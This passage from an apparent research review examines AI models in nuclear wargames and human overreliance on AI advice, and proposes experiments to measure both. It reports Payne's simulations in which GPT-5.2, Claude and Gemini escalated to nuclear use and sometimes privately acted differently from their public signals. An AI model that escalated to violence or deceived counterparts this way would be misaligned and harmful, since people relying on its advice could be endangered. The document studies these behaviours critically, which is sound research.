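Wolfe lists an invented legal framework among the model's effective moves and the false citation among its mistakes, but they look like the same move. A real government might invent a legal claim on purpose. The prompt didn't ask the model why it chose one action over another, so nobody could tell whether the invention was a bluff or an error. Players may therefore mistake a model's error for a sign of Russia's intentions.

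The institute also had no human team playing Russia to compare with the AI. It could ask Russia experts to play the same role against other groups, then have reviewers rate both sets of moves without knowing which came from the AI.

### Nuclear crises with no human players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play both sides of a game between two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

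Both sides move at the same time, and each turn has three steps. The model first *reflects* on the situation, including whether its opponent's actions have matched its words and how good its own predictions are. It then *forecasts* the opponent's next move and rates its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it *decides* on a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which can differ from the signal. It also has to explain how the action fits its forecast.

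The model writes each step before it starts the next, so it can't write a forecast afterwards to justify its action. Payne can compare its forecasts with what the opponent did, and its signals with its own actions. The written reasoning still may not have caused the decision. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

The models choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each action has a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models see only a description of the action. The side with the higher number generally gains territory, and it gains more when the gap is bigger. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident that moves the action up by one to three levels, and only the side that has the accident knows it was one.

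In one late turn, GPT-5.2 was losing territory to Gemini. Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would respond with conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 signalled and chose option 725, a set of tactical nuclear strikes. An accident then turned the strikes into strategic nuclear war.

Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through on threats. But in this turn GPT-5.2 chose the same action it had signaled, and the outcome went further only because of the accident. Gemini couldn't have reacted to the signal anyway, because each side sees the other's signal only after the turn.

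### What happened in 95% of the games

Accounts of the study disagree about what its best-known figure, 95%, refers to. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), an announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, applies it to nuclear threats. An article in War on the Rocks applies it to the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons.

Payne reports that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Separately, 95% of games reached what he calls tactical nuclear use. Each 95% figure represents 20 of the 21 games. The one game that stayed below tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

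Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but his category is a little too broad. It covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two threats (850 and 950) in which nothing is fired. Payne says that on three occasions a state threatened a strategic strike when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games and nobody used one later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

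Accidents may have inflated the count too. Payne records three cases of strategic nuclear war, but in two of them, GPT-5.2 reached that level only because of an accident. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out nuclear attack, and it did so once. The most useful number would be the share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon at its opponent. Someone could calculate this from the full results, which Payne has put online.

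Even a corrected figure would probably be high, but it wouldn't show that models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons, because no people played this game. Payne calls the rates remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders don't gain points for picking the more extreme action. Proud Prophet, a 1983 game with human players, also ended in general nuclear war.

### Why the models escalated

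Panda and Reddie think the main reason is the text models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to de-escalate a war. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the Stanford game, said it was almost as if AI understood escalation but not de-escalation, and that her team didn't really know why.

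In a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Dustin League and William Dawson suspect instead that the game's objectives lead AI players to use nuclear weapons. They had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models still avoided war and stopped the demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

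League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. If a version had three runs and none ended in nuclear use, the true rate could still be as high as 63%. Unlike in Payne's game, their players started without set goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

Payne's rules make the objectives explanation quite plausible. None of his models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which he finds "somewhat alarming", but conceding usually meant losing territory to an opponent who picked a higher number. Threatening a strategic attack also had its full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

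Escalation probably depends on the models as well as the rules. In the same scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated as far as threatening cities, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, though, so the difference could be luck.

Training can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across scenarios. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Payne emphasises the deadlines but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories. In some of those stories, the player faced the destruction of its government or country, so the stakes might have mattered more than the deadline.

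Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. On this view, training makes a model reluctant to escalate, but enough pressure can overcome that reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as explaining why models escalate, which is nearly the reverse. Payne can't test his hypothesis without access to OpenAI's training data.

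Wolfe thinks training text helps explain the opposite behaviour, ChatGPT's measured play in the Arctic game, because models learn from a broad range of writing and default to a reasonable consensus. Both claims could be true in different situations. But the explanation fits any result unless someone can say when a model will follow the strategists and when it will follow the consensus.

Other results are just as mixed. At George Mason, GPT-4 was more cautious than people, while *Human vs. Machine* found that models could be more aggressive than people in the Stanford version of the crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study that found nuclear use more likely in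 heavily automated wargames. That study predates the models in this dispute, so the text they were trained on can't explain its result, but something about how automated games represent a crisis might.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations with a model whose weights are public, because they can train it further themselves. They would give one version extra training on texts about threats and resolve, a second on texts about ending crises, and a third on unrelated texts of the same length.

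Each of the three versions would play the same crisis with and without an order to settle the dispute on its own terms. It would also play both by choosing moves from a list and by writing its own, giving $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations. The same rules would determine outcomes in every combination, with no automatic reward for the more extreme move. Judges who didn't know which combination they were scoring would count the games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

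| If the main cause is | Nuclear use should |
|---|---|
| The training text | Differ between the three versions, even without the order |
| The objective | Rise with the order in all three versions |
| The list of moves | Rise when models choose from a list, with or without the order |
| Text and objective together | Differ between the versions mainly when they have the order |

Playing 100 games per combination would give 1,200 games, 600 with the order and 600 without. The margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be at most about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect a change of roughly the size League and Dawson describe.

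The researchers should also try ordering the models to prevent war. If that reduced nuclear use as much as the other order raised it, the models might mostly be doing what they are told. Rerunning the winning combination under Payne's scoring would show how much his rules add.

The test of training text would be the weakest part. Extra training changes only a little of what a model has learned, so finding no difference between the versions wouldn't rule out an effect from the original training text. The result might also hold for only one model, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models from other companies.

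### From a model's move to a leader's decision

Panda and Reddie are right that games played only by models show how models behave. League and Dawson agree, but argue that these games should still count as wargames because AI will increasingly take part in real decisions. That is a good reason to study models' behavior in a crisis, whatever the games are called, but not to treat a model's choice as a forecast of what a president would do.

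At most, such games show what advice a model might give. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model recommends a nuclear strike in 40% of crises. If leaders who would otherwise have held back follow 2% of those recommendations, the advice causes a strike in 0.8% of crises. If they follow 30%, it causes a strike in 12%. The risk depends as much on the leaders as on the model, and Payne's games contain no information about the leaders.

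These games also don't measure the risk from the model itself very well. Payne told his models to play national leaders, one of them "unpredictable" and with a high tolerance for risk. A model may behave differently when an official asks it for options than when it plays such a leader. The AI council at George Mason came closer to an adviser's job because it wrote recommendations.

A leader could also reject the system's suggestion of a strike and still be influenced by it. After reading a plan for nuclear use, she may see a large conventional attack as moderate. Or the plan could alarm her so much that she stops using the system, even if its later advice is good. Researchers can find out which happens only by giving the advice to some people and comparing their decisions with those of people who didn't get it.

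### Using AI players to afford more games

Experiments with people rarely have enough participants. The CSIS exercises on a rival's AI had 29 players, but a precise comparison would have taken several hundred. AI players could help. League and Dawson expect hundreds of runs in hours instead of dozens over months. Payne writes that models can play thousands of games, though Payne's own tournament had only 21.

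Running more games with a model reduces random error but not bias. If people would use nuclear weapons in 30% of games and a model does so in 90%, running the model a million times will only measure the 90% more precisely. League and Dawson make the same point and want researchers to check models against something outside the model. For questions about leaders, that check has to include games with people.

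Researchers could use models to choose which games people should play. They might run 50 versions of a scenario overnight and find that in 40 of them every model does the same thing. They could then spend their limited time with officials on some of the other ten. But people might choose differently from one another in a version where the models all act alike, so people should also play a few of those 40.

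The best use may be to give a model the opponent's seat, as in the Arctic game, and keep people in the seats under study. If each side needs five players, the organisers then recruit five people instead of ten. In 2023, the China team could overhear one team but not another. A model avoids this problem because it receives only the information the organisers give it.

An imperfect opponent would matter less in this design. Suppose 40 human teams play against the same AI-run Russia, and half of them have an AI adviser. If Russia is too cautious, both halves face the same flaw, so the difference between them can still show what the adviser changed. The bias would be a problem if it made the adviser look better or worse. This might happen if the adviser and the opponent were versions of the same model, and the adviser could predict its opponent unusually well. The organisers could check for this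 by using a different model for each role and having Russia experts play the opponent in a few games.

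## What these exercises can and cannot measure

Organisers could run more games if each one cost less, but repeating a game doesn't help if it has the wrong players or unrealistic advice. Some of these faults are hard to avoid because fixing one tends to make another worse.

### The wargamer's trilemma

Wargame designers want analytical utility (data that can answer a specific question), contextual realism (a game world that resembles the real one) and player engagement (players who care what happens). Improving one of these often reduces another, a problem that *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) calls the "wargamer's trilemma".

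Realism can make a game less useful for analysis because any realistic detail might influence players' decisions. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. Naming an AI adviser after a real product would similarly bring in players' opinions of its maker. But if a game has too little detail, players may not understand what their actions mean.

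Realism can also make a game boring. Reddie and colleagues imagine a player who runs a country and must also choose her troops' rations and uniforms. A realistic game about AI advice might require hours of reading routine, correct reports. That is probably when people become careless, but few officials would volunteer to spend hours that way.

Keeping players engaged also conflicts with making the game useful for analysis. An experiment works best with few options and a fixed script, which can leave players with little reason to care. Giving them more options makes the game more interesting but increases the number of players needed for a clear result.

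Reddie and colleagues compare games with different designs. The International Crisis War Game, about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, has expert teams, fictional countries and a scripted opponent. Nothing a team does in the first round changes the second, so the data are easy to compare but the players' actions matter less. In Island Intercept, players represent the United States and China and use cyber weapons against each other, and dice help decide the results. This is more engaging, but players may act out a caricature of Beijing or Washington. The Stanford game in *Human vs. Machine* combines real countries with a scripted accident, so it somewhat limits the effect of players' actions and carries some risk of caricature.

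Reddie and colleagues suggest that wargames may be "something of a Goldilocks method" between surveys, which are easy to control but not very engaging, and real events, which nobody can control. That is a fair description, but wargames aren't always the best method, since mistakes are easier to count in a simple survey like the aircraft test than in a game.

### Students and officers in place of leaders

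Presidents and ministers rarely have a day free for a wargame, so organisers use students, officers or former officials. These stand-ins may have less experience of giving orders, and nobody will hold them responsible for a war.

The usual defence of using ordinary people in place of leaders is that the public and political elites respond alike in experiments. This defence relies on a meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) re-examines that meta-analysis. After a correction for multiple tests, the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%).

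However, two groups will also look alike if the experiment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz found that only 28 of 139 relevant treatments had a significant effect on the public. Among those 28, elites and the public differed in 12, or 43%. The 43% may be inflated, because effects that came out large by luck are more likely to be significant. But Guntermann and Lenz also cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting a real effect, so many differences could have gone unnoticed. Organisers shouldn't assume that stand-ins respond as leaders would.

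There is a little evidence about AI advice in particular. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, online workers followed wrong AI suggestions more often than tutors did. The West Point cadets also did better than the public. Both results suggest that games with untrained players could overstate how much professionals over-rely on AI. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research that found complacency (too little checking of an automated system) in experts as well as novices. Being good at a task also doesn't guarantee being good at using AI for it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI help, and one strong team relied on the AI too little.

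Organisers could give the same short task to a few dozen senior officials and to the planned stand-ins. If an AI's earlier failure changes both groups' decisions by a similar amount, the stand-ins are a reasonable choice for a larger experiment on that question. If it doesn't, the organisers will learn this before recruiting hundreds of people.

### Stress without real consequences

A player who orders a mistaken strike in a wargame faces none of the consequences a real leader would. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, calls it a leap to conclude that players behave as policymakers would when cities and millions of lives are at stake.

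Experiments on moral choices suggest that she is right to worry. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found that people's real decisions could dramatically contradict their answers to hypothetical questions. But the gap shrank step by step as the researchers added context to the hypothetical problem, which supports using detailed briefings and believable injects. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the wider evidence on whether hypothetical dilemmas predict behaviour "rather mixed", partly because many studies measured each person's answers and behaviour only once.

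In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson write that games, unlike real crises, give players a strong bias toward action. Someone who has given up a day to play may not want to spend it waiting for more information. If the AI recommends a strike and the team orders one, observers could mistake this impatience for overreliance on the AI.

The design of the game could add to the problem. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports a hypothesis by Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of war. Organisers could test this by showing half the teams the names and faces of the fictional sailors at risk.

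Every group in an experiment faces the same artificial stakes, so if 10% of teams strike without an AI and 30% strike with one, impatience can't easily explain the difference. But the comparison can mislead if fear changes how people use advice. Frightened leaders might check an AI's warning less carefully than players do, or they might refuse to act until three people have confirmed it. A game can't show which reaction is more common, so the difference it finds could be too small or too large.

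### Whether experts play as they would really decide

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, make the best-known case that wargames resemble real decisions. According to Tecott, who reviewed the article, they argue that games are immersive, can use elite players, let people interact and make them face the consequences of their decisions. They also invite other researchers to test this. Rautenbach is more confident, writing that scholars have *found* that people in wargames behave more like their real counterparts. The reasons are good, but resemblance doesn't prove that people decide the same way in games as in real life.

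Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, came closer to testing whether role-play matches real decisions, using eight real conflicts whose outcomes were known. Students who played the people involved reached the real decision in 62% of 105 runs. Game theorists predicted it 31% of the time, and students who used only their own judgement did so 32% of the time.

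This is impressive evidence that acting out a conflict can reveal something that thinking about it does not. But the 105 runs cover only eight conflicts, so they are much weaker evidence about conflicts in general than 105 separate cases would be. An article published by Knowledge at Wharton describes the conflicts in Green's earlier research as labour, commercial and civil disputes, not nuclear crises. The role-players were students, and their success is encouraging for organisers who use stand-ins, but it doesn't show that an admiral would make the same decisions in a game as in command. The students also got the decision wrong in 38% of the runs, and none of this research concerned AI advice.

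Military wargamers often cite Admiral Chester Nimitz. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes him as saying that games at the US Naval War College had prepared officers for everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze attacks. Nimitz also said that many people had played that war in many different ways. With so many versions, some were likely to match what happened. His remark also doesn't show that any officer made the same decision in a game and in the war.

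To test this directly, researchers could record how 60 officers respond to wrong advice from an AI tool in a game, then use system logs to see how the same officers check advice from a similar tool at work over the next year. If the officers who checked least in the game also checked least at work, the game would have measured a habit that carries over to their jobs. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

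### Hours with an AI instead of months

Most players have used the AI adviser for no more than a few hours, and they know someone is studying how they use it. An officer who has used a reliable system every day for six months, by contrast, may have stopped checking it.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Ten million hours is over 1,100 years of continuous use, so almost no operator will have seen a failure. Crisis games don't reproduce this long experience of reliability. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work. Crisis games don't reproduce this decline either, because they are rarely monotonous.

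Long experience with a tool can make people complacent, but it also teaches them what the tool does badly. A planner who has seen a language model produce made-up movement times in ten exercises should know to calculate them herself. A short game could therefore exaggerate overreliance among people who would have learned these weaknesses with more use, or understate it among people who would have become complacent.

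Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting people who already use the system, or by giving players access to it for ordinary work several weeks before the game. They should also record how long each player has used it. Comparing new and experienced users could show whether the problem is big enough to need a proper experiment. The comparison won't be one itself, because keen officers may have started using the system earlier.

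### Planted errors and rare ones

Suppose a warning system makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations. A game with five recommendations would have about a 0.5% chance of including a mistake, and organisers would need to run about 200 games, on average, to see one. They therefore plant errors, but this makes the system fail more often in the game than it would in reality, and people respond differently to a system that fails often.

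*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have broken even at 45, 35 and 25 cents. The tool's apparent value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People undervalued the best tool most, which looks like underreliance, though success also depended on how well they could write a prompt. Either way, the error rate that organisers choose affects the reliance they measure.

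Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Experienced radiologists and airport security officers show the same tendency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* similarly reports that people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. People will therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in a game where errors are frequent than they would at work.

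Adding more checkers may not help people catch an AI's errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it made misses more common when individuals already missed more than half of the targets. For example, if five people each independently have a 40% chance of missing an error, a majority will miss it about 32% of the time, but this rises to about 68% if each has a 60% chance.

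Organisers can place a single error after a long run of good advice, and they can vary the error rate. For example, one group could see an error in every five recommendations and another an error in every fifty. If the second group misses a much larger share of its errors, people probably miss an even larger share at work, where errors may be as rare as one in a thousand. Organisers won't know how much larger, because they haven't tested errors that rare.

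### The umpires' influence

Umpires' rulings also affect how much players trust their AI adviser. Suppose two teams follow the same AI recommendation to send frigates to a silent ship. The first team's umpire rules that the frigates deter an attack, while the second team's umpire rules that they provoke one. On the next turn, the first team will probably trust the AI more than the second team does.

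Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, calls adjudicators dominant players rather than impartial controllers. He argues that the usual methods fail on new problems, where there is little experience or data to draw on. AI advice in a nuclear crisis is such a problem. Tecott adds that adjudicators often work quickly and out of sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without admitting it. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that in the worst case, a game's result could justify a programme its sponsor already wanted.

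A working group of experienced wargamers recommended written adjudication rules, test games and an independent review board as safeguards (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). The group also wanted to stop sponsors from adjudicating or playing the home side, and suggested that they play the opponent instead. Having the sponsor play the opponent seems wrong when a company sponsors a game to test its own AI adviser, because the company would benefit if the team using its product won and would therefore have a reason to play badly.

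Replacing the umpires with software doesn't remove the problem. Compton and colleagues at the US Naval War College point out that people can argue with a human umpire's ruling but often accept a model's without question, which is automation bias among the organisers. Compton's group prefers to have experts agree on the odds of common events before play and put them in a table for the umpires. That makes sense, because anyone can check the table and every team faces the same odds.

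A fixed outcome, as in the Stanford game, also avoids the problem, but a table of odds lets players face the results of their own choices. Some teams will be luckier than others, but with enough teams, luck should roughly even out between the arms of the experiment.

### Tools replaced before the results appear

By the time researchers have recruited players for a large experiment and published the results, the AI system they tested may no longer be available. The War College team that almost lost its game in July 2025 was using GPT-4o, and seven months later the college was examining ChatGPT 5.2.

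Findings about how people respond to an AI system may last longer than findings about the system itself, such as the share of its plans that work. For example, researchers can give players scripted advice that is wrong in exactly two places to learn how people respond to errors of that kind. What they learn may still apply whichever company's model a headquarters later buys.

People's expectations of AI change over time. Researchers could track this by repeating a small version of an experiment every year with the same scripted AI advice. Any change in the results would then have to come from the players or from chance.

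### The defence that games are not meant to predict

Many wargamers would say that most of these criticisms judge wargames by the wrong standard. Compton and colleagues write that wargames are not predictive models, and that demanding statistics from them is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They value wargames for what people do when something unexpected happens and how they argue about it. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues similarly advise designers to "strive for realism, not prediction."

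An exploratory game can reveal reasoning worth taking seriously even without dozens of teams. The War College player's remark about the machine, for example, alerted the organisers to a kind of reasoning they may not have considered. Goldblum and Reddie also accept that such games can show what information policymakers want before they decide.

Tecott sees a tension in the defence, though, because anyone who has learned why people behave as they do should be able to predict at least roughly what they will do in a similar situation. She thinks Lin-Greenberg and colleagues may undersell wargames, since a well-designed game that researchers repeat many times could improve such predictions.

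Tecott seems right. Organisers who want a government to act on their findings can't also say that the findings predict nothing, because nearly every recommendation in a report on a wargame is a prediction. The finding that a team accepted the AI's plan because it was short of time describes one game, but the recommendation to give teams more time includes a prediction that they will then catch more errors.

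Players' explanations are incomplete evidence of their reasoning, since people may misreport what swayed them. A recording of the discussion helps because it shows which arguments players made before they knew the outcome.

### How many teams an experiment needs

Suppose the organisers want to tell whether people follow wrong advice 10% of the time or 30% of the time. That is close to the difference Burga found between people who had seen an AI fail once and people who hadn't. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent decisions in each arm is

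$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1=0.1$, $p_2=0.3$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.2. This gives about 62.

If a team of five makes one joint decision, it counts as one observation, not five. The experiment then needs 62 teams (310 people) in each arm, or 248 teams (1,240 people) across four arms. The Stanford researchers recruited 48 teams in a little over a year, so recruiting 248 at that pace would take more than five years.

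The organisers could need fewer people if each player also recorded a private decision. Teammates hear the same arguments, however, so their answers will be partly alike. If $\rho$ measures this likeness from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the number of people needed grows by a factor of $1+(5-1)\rho$:

| Likeness of teammates' decisions ($\rho$) | People per arm | Teams per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 13 |
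| 0.2 | 112 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 186 | 38 |
| 1 | 310 | 62 |

Private decisions can't replace the team's joint decision, because a persuasive colonel may lead a team to an order that most members privately doubted. But private decisions are easy to collect and could show whether the discussion corrected the AI's error or spread it.

Smaller rates require far more data to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, wrong AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. An experiment would need about 1,350 decisions per arm to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. A wargame can't supply that many, though an online task might.

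A run of successes can also be misleading. If a team catches the AI's error in all ten games, the true failure rate could still be

$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

or 26%, at the 95% upper bound. To show that the rate is below 1%, organisers would need 299 games in a row without a failure. A ministry that has run one successful exercise has learned very little about how often its staff would fail.

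### An exercise that avoids the main faults

A better exercise could use a fictional maritime crisis and teams of five officers or officials. The organisers would randomly assign each team to one of four experimental conditions. Each team would start with ten short practice cases, in which it sees how reliable its adviser is.

| Arm | What the team sees in practice |
|---|---|
| No adviser | Ten cases and their outcomes |
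| Human adviser | An analyst who is right ten times |
| AI with a clean record | An AI that is right ten times |
| AI that has failed once | An AI that is right nine times and wrong once |

All the advised teams would then get the same advice, word for word, on the same kind of screen. Comparing the analyst with the AI that has the same record would show whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine. Comparing the two AI arms would show the effect of one failure. The teams without an adviser would show how often people make the same mistakes unaided.

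Burga's experiment couldn't show whether what people learn from one failure carries over to other kinds of error. To test this, half the teams in the last arm should see a false alarm during practice, and the other half should see the AI call a real threat harmless.

The main game would have eight turns with one decision each, and the organisers would fix the right answers beforehand. The advice would be right on turns one to four and on turn six, and wrong on turns five and seven. Half the teams would get a false alarm on turn five and a false reassurance on turn seven, and the other half would get them in the opposite order. On turn eight the adviser would fail to mention an attack that is visible in the raw reports, to test for omission errors. At least two of the correct recommendations should contradict what most people think at first, or the game will contain few chances to reject good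 advice. The organisers can find suitable cases in test games.

On every turn, the team would read the reports, write down a decision and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It would then see the advice, have five minutes to check the reports again and make a final decision. Teams without an adviser would get the same five minutes. Their results would also show how many teams drop a right answer just because they were asked to think again.

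The software would log which reports the team opened after the advice arrived and how long it spent on each. A team that accepted a false alarm in ten seconds should check more, while one that studied the radar data for four minutes and misread it needs better training or clearer data.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scoring scheme that would suit this design:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Score |
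|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the adviser |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Underreliance |

The scheme leaves out cases in which the team's first decision and the advice agree, but the confidence ratings help there. If a team is wrong and its confidence rises from 55 to 90 after the AI agrees with it, the advice has done harm even though the decision stayed the same. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

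The results of each decision would carry over to the next turn. Umpires would use written rules and a table of odds to decide how many sailors die or how the rival country reacts, and they wouldn't know which arm a team was in. But the facts each team has to judge would stay the same whatever had happened before, so every team would still face the same eight tests.

Before the first game, the organisers would publish the scoring rules, the number of teams and the main comparison. A sensible main comparison is how often teams in each of the two AI arms follow the wrong advice on turn five. Later turns can't be used for this comparison, because by then teams have seen the result of turn five and know their adviser was wrong. The organisers could use those turns to study how teams recover from an error.

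Overreliance can occur only in teams whose first answer was right. If three quarters of teams start with the right answer, the organisers need about 83 teams per arm to get 62 usable decisions. With four arms and five people per team, that means 332 teams and 1,660 people, more than any single institution is likely to recruit. Teams of three would reduce the total to 996 people, and several military colleges could share the work.

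Counting only those teams could hide some of the harm. People who expect a flawless AI to help them may put less effort into their first answer, so more of them may start out wrong and be left out of the count. The organisers should therefore also compare the final decisions of *all* teams, separately for right and wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. On a set of difficult questions, AI assistance made people much more accurate when the AI was right but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

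### What the exercise would still miss

Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people punished an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. This design can't test that because it has no human adviser who fails once, and adding one would require a fifth arm and 83 more teams. Asking teams to decide before they see the advice may also make them rely on it less than a real staff would if it saw the AI's assessment first. The exercise would also last only a day, with errors in more than one tenth of the cases and no real lives at risk.

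Operational logs could fill some of these gaps, because they record what people do at work over months. Researchers could use them to measure how often officers override a system and whether they spend less time checking it as they get used to it. Rautenbach describes reports that Israeli intelligence officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds verifying a target from an AI system called Lavender. The claim comes from six unnamed officers and remains largely unverified, but researchers could check it against logs.

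Logs don't show whether the advice was right. To find out, investigators would have to examine a random sample of recommendations, including those officers rejected. If they looked only at disasters, they would find people who followed bad advice but miss those who refused good advice. Militaries also keep most of these records secret and may release the ones that make them look good.

Incident reports are easier to get. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a language model to screen reports of AI incidents for cases in which people trusted a system too much. This can reveal kinds of failure that game designers hadn't thought of, but it can't show how often people overrely on AI, because nobody files a report when an officer checks a recommendation and correctly accepts it.

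Long simulator studies would be the best way to study rare errors. For example, 62 operators in each arm could work 50 simulated shifts and receive 20 recommendations per shift. Researchers could make exactly one of each operator's 1,000 recommendations wrong, at a random point in the last ten shifts, when the operator would have weeks of experience with the system. This would give the 62 decisions per arm from the earlier calculation. However, it would require 3,100 shifts per arm, and the operators would still know that nobody could die.

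Researchers could avoid that last problem by planting errors in a working system, but a false attack warning in a live command post might start a real response. The most dangerous errors can therefore be tested safely only in a simulator.
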